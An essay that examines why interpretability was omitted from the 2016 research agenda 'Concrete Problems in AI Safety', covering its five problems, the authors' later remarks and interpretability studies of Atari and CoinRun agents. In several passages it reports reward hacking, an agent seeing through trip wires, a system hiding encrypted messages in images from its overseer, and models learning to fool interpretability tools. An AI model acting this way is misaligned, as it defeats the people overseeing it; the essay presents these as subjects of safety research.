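# Why interpretability was not among the five problems of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

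## The 2016 paper and what it says about interpretability

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda published by Amodei, Olah and colleagues in June 2016, describes five problems that researchers would need to solve to keep machine learning systems from doing harm by accident. These systems learn their behavior from data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. The five problems are negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift.

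Interpretability is not among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained model has learned and how it produces its outputs. It is needed because of how people build neural networks, the kind of model behind most recent progress in AI. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the network produces the right outputs, but a person who reads those settings afterwards learns almost nothing about why it produces them. The 2016 paper calls this research transparency and gives it one line in a list of related topics near the end.

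Six people wrote the paper. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Paul Christiano was at UC Berkeley, and John Schulman was at OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. Amodei and Olah are marked as equal contributors. Olah also wrote Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote OpenAI's, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), and credited the Google Brain researchers with leading the work. Both announcements go through the five problems, and neither mentions transparency.

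The omission of interpretability is puzzling because Olah, one of the paper's co-authors, was already known for research on it. In an August 2016 interview with Seth Baum, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei introduced Olah as his main co-author and mentioned his work on visualization first. The omission therefore can't be explained by saying that nobody involved had thought much about the subject.

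### Accidents and the five problems

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as harmful behavior that nobody intended and that can result when people design an AI system badly. In an accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the resulting system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. They leave aside harm caused by people who deliberately turn a system against others. They also leave aside privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI, though they say they strongly support work on all of these.

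"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by "where in the process things went wrong", meaning the usual process for building a learning system. Designers first choose an objective function, a formal measure that training will push up or down, such as the share of words a speech recognizer gets wrong or the share of games a Go program wins. Then they train the system. In supervised learning, the model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent takes actions in an environment and receives rewards for the results, so the objective function is called the reward. The paper illustrates each of the five problems with the same imaginary robot, which cleans up messes in an office.

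Two of the problems arise when the designer has chosen the wrong objective. More training doesn't fix them, because such an objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Negative side effects are damage to things that the objective leaves out. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path, it loses no reward by knocking the vase over. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else in the room that could break. In reward hacking, the robot finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can disable its own vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make new ones.

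Scalable oversight concerns an objective that the designer knows, or could find out by asking a person, but cannot practically check often. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray cellphone. It would always get this right if it asked everyone in the office about every object, but, as Amodei remarked in the interview with Conn and Baum, nobody would sell such a robot. So it has to learn from a few real answers and many easily obtained hints, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it may extrapolate badly from them.

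The last two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, can arise even when the designer has the objective right. The harm comes from the learning process, when the system acts on mistaken beliefs because its training data is too thin or badly chosen, or its model is not expressive enough. An RL agent learns by trying things, and safe exploration means keeping it from trials with terrible results. A cleaning robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. A robot that learned to clean on factory floors might use chemicals far too harsh for an office, or try to wash the office pet with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that a system facing such a shift should often perform well anyway, and should be able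 to tell when it is performing badly.

### Three mentions of transparency

The word "interpretability" never occurs in the paper. "Transparency" occurs three times, in Sections 3, 5 and 8, but it refers to understanding what goes on in a model only in Section 8, which surveys what other communities were doing. The last part of that section, "Related problems in safety", lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as topics that researchers had begun to take up as they thought about the social effects of AI, with a question for each. The full entry on transparency is "Transparency: How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?", followed by four citations.

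Olah wrote or co-wrote two of the four. His essay *Visualizing Representations* (2015) presents ways of picturing high-dimensional data as a step toward understanding the internal operations of deep networks. *Inceptionism* (2015), by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, describes simple techniques for looking inside image-recognition networks. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), by Jason Yosinski and colleagues, presents tools for seeing what each layer of such a network responds to. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016), the newest of the four, Anh Nguyen and colleagues used a second network to generate the pictures.

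Most of this work relies on activation maximization. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, often a single neuron, and gives the network a starting image, which may be random noise. A program then keeps the network's settings fixed and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that strengthen the neuron's response. In symbols, if a(x) is the neuron's response to an image x, the program searches for the x that maximizes a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty on images that look like static rather than photographs. The result is a picture of what the neuron detects. Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, later described such pictures as idealized examples of what a network is trying to find.

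"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says little about how these topics relate to accidents, and it doesn't address transparency separately. Amodei and colleagues write that many topics of this sort are "closely related to or overlap with the issue of accidents". They add that research on all six is urgent and has great promise, and that they expect fruitful intersections with their own five problems. These remarks apply to privacy and policy as much as to transparency. The paper doesn't explain how seeing inside a network would help with the cleaning robot.

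Transparency also has a slightly weaker place in the paper than the other topics listed in Section 8. Before turning to accidents, the introduction names several other worries about AI: privacy, security, fairness, economic effects, and military uses. These match the other five entries in Section 8 fairly well. Military use corresponds to abuse, and the paper cites the same open letter on autonomous weapons for both. Nothing on that list corresponds to transparency. This is weak evidence, since an introduction need not cover everything. But it leaves transparency's exclusion from the five problems less explained than fairness's. The first page says that the authors support work on fairness but are writing about another class of problem, while the only evidence about transparency is its position in Section 8.

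The other two uses of the word concern agents whose behavior is easy to understand. Section 3, on side effects, describes Greg Wayne's suggestion of a "reward autoencoder". An ordinary autoencoder has one network that compresses an input into a short code and another that rebuilds the input from the code. In Wayne's version, the input is the agent's reward function and the code is the agent's behavior. Training would favor actions from which an observer can easily infer the agent's goal, a property called "goal transparency". "Concrete Problems" suggests that this might reduce side effects, because a robot that breaks things on its way to the box leaves an observer less sure of its goal.

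That scheme doesn't require looking inside the network, because the observer works only from the agent's actions. The observer also recovers the reward function that the designers supplied, whereas an interpretability researcher wants to know what the network learned from it, which may differ.

In Section 5, on scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats transparency as behavior that training might encourage in an agent. The section describes a setup called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and draws heavily on an informal essay by Christiano. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions, but its performance counts on all of them. It therefore has to rely on readily available signals that predict the reward, such as whether the user of a cleaning robot seems happy with the room, and it benefits from keeping those signals accurate. If the robot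 hid a mess under the rug, the user's reaction would no longer be a guide to the real reward. The paper therefore suggests that this arrangement "may incentivize communication and transparency by the agent". A robot trained this way would have a reason to show people what it had done, though they would still be judging it by what it showed them.

### Where inspection would have fitted

Several of the paper's proposals call for a way to check on a system before it does damage, and a reader who knows later interpretability work might expect the paper to mention interpretability there. The clearest case is trip wires, which are meant to alert people if an agent tries to hack its reward. Amodei and colleagues suggest planting a few weaknesses that the agent could exploit but should not, monitoring them, and stopping the agent as soon as it exploits one. But a trip wire tests behavior, which a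 capable enough agent can adjust. They point out that such an agent could "see through" the trap, leave it alone and do something less obvious.

An alternative is to look for the fault inside the network. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's interpretation of Olah's later views, ranks this use of interpretability first. Before deploying a model, its builders examine what it has learned, and if they find a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard the model and try again. This depends on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools, as the post acknowledges. Inspection therefore has a weakness much like the trip wire's and would not have settled the matter. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists ten possible remedies for reward hacking and openly admits that several have weaknesses, so it could have included inspection as an eleventh.

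Two of the ten come close to dealing with a system's internals. Under "careful engineering", "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recommends testing parts of the system or using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Yet Section 8 says that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning, and it names no substitute there. "Adversarial blinding" would deny an agent any information about how its reward is generated. Its designers would presumably want to confirm that the model lacked this information, but the paper does not discuss how.

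"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns that a neural network used to compute rewards may assign absurdly high values to some unusual inputs, and that an agent seeking reward may find them. Activation maximization, an interpretability method, searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen part of a network. Applied to the reward network's output, it could reveal some of the inputs an agent might exploit. This is an inference from how the method works, and the paper does not draw the connection. The paper recommends borrowing existing defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

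Distributional shift is another problem to which interpretability might apply. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is most concerned here with silent failures. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its answers. A safety check can fail in the same way if it depends on a trained network, for example to detect whether the route ahead is clear. The remedies the paper reviews are mostly statistical. One weights each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is the probability of an input x in training and p\*(x) is its probability in use, so that examples resembling the new data count more. This method assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers has stayed the same, which the paper calls untestable, so the remedy can itself fail silently. Another method estimates a model's error rate on unlabeled data from assumptions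 about how its errors are distributed.

A researcher can apply either method without investigating which features of the audio the speech recognizer uses. The section comes closest to discussing the inside of a trained model when it briefly mentions model repair, in which engineers alter the model to ensure that it has certain safety properties.

A year later, in his interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei described what interpretability could do. He said that explaining a network's decisions could help people make sure that systems are not "doing the right thing for the wrong reasons", since such a system might do the wrong thing in another circumstance. This is essentially the problem of distributional shift. He thought that explanations could also help with feedback, which is the concern of scalable oversight. At least one of the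 two lead authors could therefore easily connect interpretability to two of the paper's five problems in 2017, but the interview does not show whether he had those connections in mind in 2016.

### No stated reason

When Wiblin asked which important problems lay outside the five, Amodei began his reply with "One thing we didn't discuss in the paper is the issue of transparency". He called it a pretty important problem, mentioned Olah's work on it, and later wondered aloud how understanding a network's many pieces would lead to something people could act on. He did not say why he and his co-authors had left it out. In the 2016 interview, he had gone through all five problems without mentioning transparency, although Conn had used the word in her opening remarks.

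The paper does not explain the choice either. Amodei and colleagues state that they aim to present a few problems that are "ready for experimentation today" and that matter for the most advanced systems. They do not claim that the list is complete, but they also do not report having judged transparency by those criteria and rejected it.

Any explanation is therefore an inference from the text and from what its authors did before and afterwards. Four explanations are worth testing. First, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its problems by the kind of fault that leads to an accident, and interpretability may have been left out because it is a way to find faults rather than a kind of fault. Second, the authors were thinking mainly of RL agents that act in the world, whereas the best-known visualization work dealt with networks that classify images. Third, interpretability research may have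 been too young in 2016 to be presented as ready for experiments. Fourth, the authors may have wanted problems that skeptical machine learning researchers would accept as ordinary technical work, with clear experiments and ideally a benchmark, which is a fixed task with a score for comparing methods. More than one of these could be true. The authors' other research agendas can help tell them apart, because an author who included interpretability when the format or audience was different may have left it out in 2016 for reasons specific to that paper.

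## Interpretability as a way to find faults, not a type of fault

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts problems by "where in the process things went wrong". Suppose two cleaning robots have learned the same behavior and knock over the same vase, but engineers can understand only one robot's network. Under this scheme, both accidents happened because the designers rewarded the robot for moving a box and forgot about the vase. The difference between the networks didn't cause either accident, so it doesn't affect how the accidents are classified.

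"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces accidents to a bad objective, too few checks on a good one, or a faulty learning process. Nearly all neural networks in 2016 were hard to interpret, including those that did their jobs well, so opacity alone can't explain why one system causes an accident and another doesn't. This is the best argument that the paper's sorting rule left interpretability out.

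Interpretability could also help with any of the five problems, which makes it awkward to list beside them. Inspecting the robot's network might show that it ignores vases, that it optimizes for a camera view free of dirt rather than a clean floor, or that it has never learned to avoid electrical outlets. Each finding would be evidence of a fault the paper already names.

A parable about tanks shows the same division between a fault and the means of finding it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell it in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a research agenda published a month after "Concrete Problems" by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. In the parable, the US Army builds a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers become suspicious.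 They discover that every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to measure brightness. In the terms of "Concrete Problems", the fault was badly chosen training data. The researchers found it by inspecting, apparently, the photographs and not the network.

People who work on interpretability often describe it as a way to find faults. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that it could help engineers find the mechanism behind a failure and fix the cause, and notes that the fix need not involve interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, says that people often describe such work as "a safety tool".

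A milder version of the explanation, which doesn't rely on the argument about categories, is that interpretability was a related subject with its own researchers, and a paper that promised only "a few" problems could leave it to them. Section 8 gives this some support. It introduces transparency and the other related topics with the words "Aside from work directly on accidents", which suggests that the paper treats transparency as at most indirectly about accidents. Interpretability did have its own researchers. The survey by Taylor and colleagues covers ways to picture what a network represents, ways to explain a single decision with a simpler model, and models that people can read from the start, such as short lists of rules for medical predictions.

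But the list of five includes subjects that already had their own researchers. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their problems and refer readers to two existing reviews of it. They write that a full review of the work relevant to distributional shift would have needed a separate paper. The promise of "a few" problems also does little to explain why interpretability was left out, because it would equally explain a list that included interpretability and left out safe exploration.

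### The comparison with scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the hardest of the five problems to reconcile with the argument from the sorting rule. It is defined by a human limit, since people can judge the robot's work but can't practically do so often. Someone could define a parallel problem by another human limit, where the designer can watch everything the robot does but can't tell what it has learned. It isn't obvious why checking too rarely should count as a place where things go wrong if checking too shallowly does not.

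Scalable oversight also cuts across the other problems, much as inspection does, yet it got its own heading. Amodei and colleagues write that relying on easily obtained signals makes side effects and reward hacking worse. A person who studied the office carefully would mark the robot down for a broken vase, but a quick check for visible dirt would miss it. One proposal for safe exploration is to have a human approve risky actions, which, they note, "runs into the scalable oversight problem".

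Taylor and colleagues came close to writing the parallel problem. One of their eight research topics, informed oversight, is how to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance accurately. In their example of a system that writes novels, a human much more intelligent than the system may still fail to notice that it has plagiarized a book, because copying with small changes is easier than detecting the copy. In a more extreme example, a system that draws pictures of cats hides encrypted messages in the least significant bits of each image. Without the key, even a more intelligent supervisor can't distinguish these images from pictures with no hidden message.

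They also distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, the problem in the 2016 paper. Scalable oversight deals with human feedback that is hard to obtain, whereas in informed oversight feedback may be easy to obtain, but the person giving it may be wrong because the system is complex and possibly deceptive. They review transparency research under this topic because it could let an overseer evaluate "a system's internal reasons for decisions". MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), pairs the two problems in a chart of sometimes very rough correspondences, and describes the aim as more transparent systems that help operators understand why a system chose an action.

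Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, was probably familiar with the idea. Taylor and colleagues cite him for a detailed discussion of informed oversight and say that conversations with him inspired some of their topics. Yet they did not make transparency one of their eight topics either. They treat it as a good first step toward informed oversight, but the new research they propose on that topic is about systems that produce an action together with a report on it, such as a novel and a list of the books it borrows from. In the summer of 2016, then, researchers could write an agenda with a topic that had room for interpretability and still think of interpretability as a means to something else.

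A good reply to the comparison is that scarce oversight causes bad training, while opacity does not. A robot that receives its true reward one time in a hundred will learn something different from one that receives it every time. But if engineers found a way to read a finished network and did nothing with what they read, the network would behave as before.

How well the reply works depends on what engineers do with the information. Olah gave a talk at MIT in September 2018, listed on MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar* page as *Interpretability and Safety*. In the abstract, he asked whether interpretability techniques could be used to audit networks or to find right decisions made for bad reasons, which are both ways of finding faults. But he also asked whether the techniques could allow "human feedback on the decision process, rather than just the final decision". With such feedback, what people can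 see inside a network affects what it learns.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Olah called "pretty accurate" in a comment beneath it, quotes an article he wrote with colleagues. They argued that human feedback may fail to correct a model's fault if the fault rarely shows up in its behavior during training, but that feedback on how the model reaches its decisions might still correct it. If that is right, the trainers of an opaque network lack a useful signal, and opacity is a cause of bad training in much the same sense as scarce oversight. Olah and his colleagues also warned that a model trained to look good through interpretability tools might learn to fool the people using them. They made the argument after 2016, however, and there is no evidence that any of the 2016 paper's six authors had it in mind when they chose the five problems.

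### Detection in the paper

The paper covers detection despite its sorting rule. In the section on distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues write that a better way to detect silent failures "seems critical to building safe and predictable systems". They also want a model to recognize when data differs from its training data, as well as behave robustly on it.

In most of that section, though, the system detects its own failures. The proposed experiment is to train a speech recognizer on a standard set of recordings and then test whether its confidence is well calibrated on noisy or accented speech. A recognizer is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. Engineers can measure calibration without knowing how the recognizer works. Examining a network to find out what it has learned is a different task, and it could in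 principle uncover a fault before any failure occurs.

The trip wires in the section on reward hacking are closer to an inspection tool, because they alert people. Amodei and colleagues admit that trip wires don't solve reward hacking, but include them because they may reduce the risk "or at least provide diagnostics". Helping people find a fault could therefore be reason enough to include a proposal in the paper.

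The sorting rule applies only to the five headings. It gives a fairly good reason why interpretability is not one of them, but it doesn't explain why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes diagnostic methods among the approaches under those headings and still does not suggest looking inside a network.

### What a sixth problem might have looked like

The 2016 paper presents each problem with a question about the cleaning robot, an example of what could go wrong, some approaches, and one or more experiments. For comparison, the passage below, which is not from the paper, applies that format to interpretability.

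Interpretability methods could help us find out which rule a cleaning robot follows before we put it to work. Suppose that during training all the trash lay on the floor and everything worth keeping lay on a desk. A robot that has learned to throw away whatever is on the floor will pass every test, but in a real office it will throw away a phone that somebody has dropped. Researchers could use activation maximization to picture what the robot's trash detector responds to, or fit a simple model around one of its decisions to see whether the object or the floor beneath it mattered more. They could also build the detector as a short list of rules that a person can read, and measure how much accuracy is lost. To test how well faults can be found this way, one researcher could plant faults in trained networks and count how many a colleague identifies when given only the altered networks and not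 allowed to look at their mistakes.

The survey by Taylor and colleagues covers work on all three approaches, so they were not identified only in hindsight. The experiment came later and follows the "auditing game" that *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes as a way for his team at OpenAI to measure progress. In the example there, one researcher alters a network so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to work out what has changed.

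So interpretability fits the format easily, but it fits the sorting rule less well, as the dropped phone shows. The accident happened because the training data never included anything valuable on the floor, which the paper already classes as distributional shift. Any other example would have the same difficulty, because the fault that interpretability reveals will be a bad objective, a misleading signal or a gap in the data. Scalable oversight is less dependent on the other problems. A robot that has seen too few true rewards can mistake a cellphone for trash even if its designers know exactly what they want and the office is just like the one it trained in.

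A lack of inspection could have counted as a problem if *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had sorted problems by what a safety effort lacks, or by what the research is for. Later work has categories for it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, lists "lack of monitoring" as one of eight types of risk and places interpretability papers under it. Mallah's (2017) map of safety research, which borrows heavily from the 2016 paper, has entries for monitoring, transparency and the interpretability of black boxes. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) makes identifying hazards one of four main areas.

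Amodei and colleagues don't explain why they sorted problems by the origin of the fault. They write only that "we can categorize" problems this way, and their abstract describes five problems "categorized according to" where each one originates. That wording is consistent with two possible histories. They may have started from the rule and looked for problems that fit it, in which case the rule could have kept interpretability out. Or they may have chosen five problems that interested them and then found a way to arrange them, in which case the rule doesn't explain the choice.

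### The scheme applied to real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) found real cases that matched the scheme's definitions of safe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight, and asked what each definition failed to capture. The short workshop paper came from the AI Now Institute, a research center then at New York University. It appeared online in January 2024, though its latest references are from 2020.

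For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, and in May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot crashed into a truck near Williston, Florida. News reports concentrated on the software's failure to recognize a pedestrian outside a crosswalk and the white side of a truck against the sky. By their account, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the United States, put more weight on the people and companies around the software. Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did, and the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case, it found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and had not understood its limits.

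Raji and Dobbe's main example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. They also cite the millions of faces needed to train facial recognition and the badly paid workers who label data. In the 2016 paper, side effects come from what an agent does in its environment. Raji and Dobbe object that building a system can do harm before the system acts, and that its owners sometimes know about the harm and accept it.

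For scalable oversight, their example was a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from learning from patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after regulators approved a new drug on the basis of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, but there were too few cases to change Watson's recommendations. The program closed before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

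Raji and Dobbe conclude that the scheme neglects everyday engineering mistakes, that researchers should check their categories against real cases, and that safety depends on many people besides the designer. The Uber case is the most relevant to the sorting rule. The company could check on its drivers but seldom did, so an important cause of the crash lay outside both the objective and the training. If the 2016 scheme had included a stage for checks before and during use, opacity could have counted as a fault there, because it makes one kind of check impossible.

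They don't make that argument, and they don't include opacity among the gaps they identify. They come closest when discussing the Tesla driver, where they note that people struggle to know when to take over if a system's limits are "not clearly communicated". A plain warning to the driver might have addressed that problem without anyone examining the network. The omission slightly supports the view that opacity isn't naturally a type of accident. But they picked cases to fit definitions already in the 2016 paper, and they did not revisit reward hacking or distributional shift. They also gave less weight to the recognition errors in the two crashes, which are the kind of fault a researcher might hope to find by inspecting a vision network.

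## The focus on reinforcement learning agents

Amodei and colleagues may have left interpretability out because they were thinking about different systems from those interpretability researchers were studying. In 2016, most people who looked inside networks were studying image classifiers, which only label pictures. Tools for understanding classifiers may not have seemed to belong in a paper about what agents might do.

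The paper's reasons for expecting more accidents fit this explanation. RL was becoming more promising, and it ties an agent closely to its environment because each action changes what the agent meets next. Agents and environments were getting more complex, which gives an agent more things to damage and more ways to hack its reward. AI systems were also gaining autonomy. Amodei and colleagues write that systems which only make recommendations "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas people can't always correct a machine that controls an industrial process. An image classifier usually only makes recommendations. In the conclusion, Amodei and colleagues describe their subject as accidents in "machine learning systems and particularly reinforcement learning agents".

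Most of the experiments that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes also use agents. For side effects, an agent would move a block through a room of vases whose arrangement changes every time. For reward hacking, researchers would give an agent a "delusion box" that lets it distort its own perception and appear to earn a high reward. For scalable oversight, an agent would balance a pole, and later play Atari games, while seeing its reward in only 10 percent of its attempts. For safe exploration, the paper suggests a set of toy worlds with catastrophes that a clever agent could predict. Only distributional shift has a main experiment without an agent, so a researcher with tools for image classifiers would have had little to contribute to the other four problems.

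### What Amodei and Olah said about agents

In the August 2016 interview that Conn published, Amodei said he had become particularly interested in RL "in the last year". He mentioned robots, self-driving cars, and Google's recent announcement that it was using RL to control power in its data centers. He thought that more can go wrong, often in mundane ways, once a system controls physical things directly.

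But his account of how he became interested in AI safety begins with supervised learning. He had noticed how badly speech recognizers handled accents and background noise that were missing from their training data. At Google, he saw the reaction to a photo-labeling system that had classified people of color as gorillas. RL seems to have strengthened a worry he already had about classifiers.

Olah made a similar comparison in 2019, when a reader of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* asked whether the post assumed that RL agents are generally more dangerous than other models. Olah said yes and wrote that RL agents have "a much wider range of accident concerns" than models trained by supervised learning or by unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels.

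They were discussing "microscope AI", an alternative to building agents. Researchers would train a network only to make predictions, inspect what it had learned about the world, and then decide for themselves what to do. The post connects this idea to Olah's 2015 essay on visualizing representations, which compared them to a telescope, remarkable mostly for what it reveals about the stars. If Olah still saw visualization mainly as a way to learn about data in 2016, he had less reason to put it in a paper about agents causing accidents. This is a guess about his thinking, and his comment about agents came three years after the paper.

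### Which of the five problems need reinforcement learning

Amodei and colleagues write that some of their problems "only make sense in the context of RL", but they don't say which. Safe exploration is the clearest case, because a classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs takes no actions while it learns.

Negative side effects require a system that changes its surroundings, but the system need not have learned through RL. A hand-programmed robot could also break a vase while moving a box. Still, the paper discusses side effects in RL agents, and several of its remedies change the agent's reward, for example by penalizing the agent for changing its surroundings.

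Reward hacking can happen without reinforcement learning. One of the paper's examples is a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies its best solutions and keeps the improvements. Researchers used one to design a circuit that would keep time, and it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Another example is a program that shows popular advertisements in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, so clicks stop being a good measure of which advertisements are useful. Amodei and colleagues still expect reward hacking to become more common as agents grow more complex.

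"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" names scalable oversight and distributional shift as problems that RL complicates, which implies that both exist without it. The section on oversight is mostly about RL agents, but it also covers "distant supervision", in which people give a system general hints instead of judging its individual decisions. For instance, people might tell a language-processing program that sentences contain at least one noun on average. Distributional shift applies to any model that makes predictions. A medical classifier given data unlike its training data may be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks it.

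By this count, safe exploration requires RL, side effects require a system that acts, and the other three problems can arise in systems that are not RL agents. The section on distributional shift is the hardest to reconcile with the RL explanation because it is largely about prediction. Its main example is speech recognition, even though Amodei and colleagues had cited speech systems as having limited potential for harm. They were evidently willing to discuss models that only make recommendations, so an RL focus can't by itself explain why they didn't also discuss tools for inspecting such models.

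A focus on agents could even have been a reason to include interpretability. If agents can do more damage than classifiers, it matters more to find out what they have learned. The focus on RL therefore explains the omission only if interpretability tools were of little use on agents, or if the authors at least believed that they were.

### Early work on Atari agents

Some researchers were already looking inside RL agents. Four months before "Concrete Problems", Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, examined deep Q-networks, which learn to play Atari games from screen images. For each possible action in a given game state, such a network estimates the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

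They trained a network on each of three games, let it play, and collected 120,000 game states. For each state, they recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer, the layer just before its output. They then used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a map, to place states close together if the network represented them similarly. They colored the map by features such as the ball's position or the oxygen a submarine had left, and drew arrows showing how the agent moved between regions. They also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the network's estimates.

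In Breakout, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball, the map showed that the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. In Seaquest, a submarine has to shoot enemies and rescue divers, with a large bonus for bringing up six divers at once. The agent never collected more than two, and a saliency map suggested that it sometimes mistook divers for enemies and shot at them. The agent scored about 5,000 points, while human experts scored about 100,000.

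In the result most relevant to the 2016 paper, saliency maps indicated that the networks were using the score digits on the screen to estimate future rewards. In Breakout, the second wall of bricks looks just like the first except for the score, and the best agents of the time earned about 450 of the 896 available points, roughly one wall's worth. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that reliance on the digits kept agents from applying what they had learned on the first wall to the second, and suggested removing the digits from the input. In the terms of the 2016 paper, this would be a failure under distributional shift, and Zahavy and colleagues found a possible cause by looking inside an RL agent.

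The 2016 paper proposes an Atari experiment in which an agent sees few true rewards and has to rely on the displayed score. In a harder version, the agent could change the display without changing the real score. A saliency map could have helped researchers check whether the agent was relying on the digits, but the paper doesn't suggest one.

Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires someone to write the features for coloring the map by hand. A reviewer for ICML, which published the work, called the method "largely a manual process". Another complained that some conclusions were specific to Atari, and a third wanted to see the proposed fixes tested. One reviewer also questioned the evidence about the score. The network's representation changed sharply when the score gained a digit, but an object disappeared from the screen at the same moment, and the map couldn't show which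 of the two caused the change.

A longer version of the work, completed after the 2016 paper, came closer to a practical safety check. Zahavy and colleagues built a simplified model of how an agent moves between regions of the map, and used it to raise an alarm when play began to resemble the agent's worst games. In Breakout, games with no alarm scored 36 percent above the average for all games. The difference was 20 percent in Seaquest and 4.7 percent in Pacman. The model could identify bad games, but nobody took over from the agent when the alarm sounded, so the experiment did not show that a person could have rescued them.

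Interpretability work on RL agents was rare. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) contrasted the abundance of research on explaining image classifiers with "very little work" on deep RL agents. A year later, *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) made the same comparison and pointed to practical obstacles. Training agents took a lot of computing power, different algorithms were hard to study with the same software, and researchers shared trained agents much less often than trained vision models. Agents could still be inspected, but these obstacles help explain why someone writing about them in 2016 could cite far more work on image networks. All four works cited in the transparency entry of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are about image networks.

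Greydanus and colleagues also showed that inspecting an agent could reveal something that watching it play did not. They made saliency maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, and it seemed to be luring the opponent out of position before a winning shot. The maps showed that as the agent lined up the shot, its output depended almost entirely on its own paddle and not on the ball. The opponent always behaved the same way, so the agent had apparently learned a fixed sequence of moves that might fail against a different opponent.

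In another experiment, they trained one agent to copy an expert using hints hidden in extra pixels, and a second agent to copy the expert from the game itself. The two agents looked almost identical when they played. When engineering students watched ordinary videos, 48 percent said the agent that used the hints had the more robust strategy, and 35 percent chose the other. When saliency maps were added, 26 percent chose the agent that used the hints and 58 percent chose the other. A fairly simple tool helped people without much training notice that an RL agent was doing well for the wrong reason.

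### A later test with Olah

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) applied a wider set of interpretability tools to an RL agent. Olah, a co-author, guided the project's direction, and Schulman, another author of the 2016 paper, is among those thanked for discussions and help. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, saws and pits to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few.

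Activation maximization, the method behind much of the visualization work that the 2016 paper cites, mostly failed. Beyond the network's first layer, it produced only "featureless clouds of color", and nothing the researchers changed made a noticeable difference. They believe it failed because CoinRun requires little visual skill. An agent can recognize objects by small patterns of pixels, and a search through all possible images finds strange ones that activate the same detectors.

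Hilton and colleagues had more success with other tools. They searched real game images for those that most strongly activated each part of the network, and found parts that responded to coins, saws and enemies. They also used attribution, which estimates how much each part contributes to an output, here the agent's predicted chance of finishing the level. This prediction once rose from 95 to 98 percent because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

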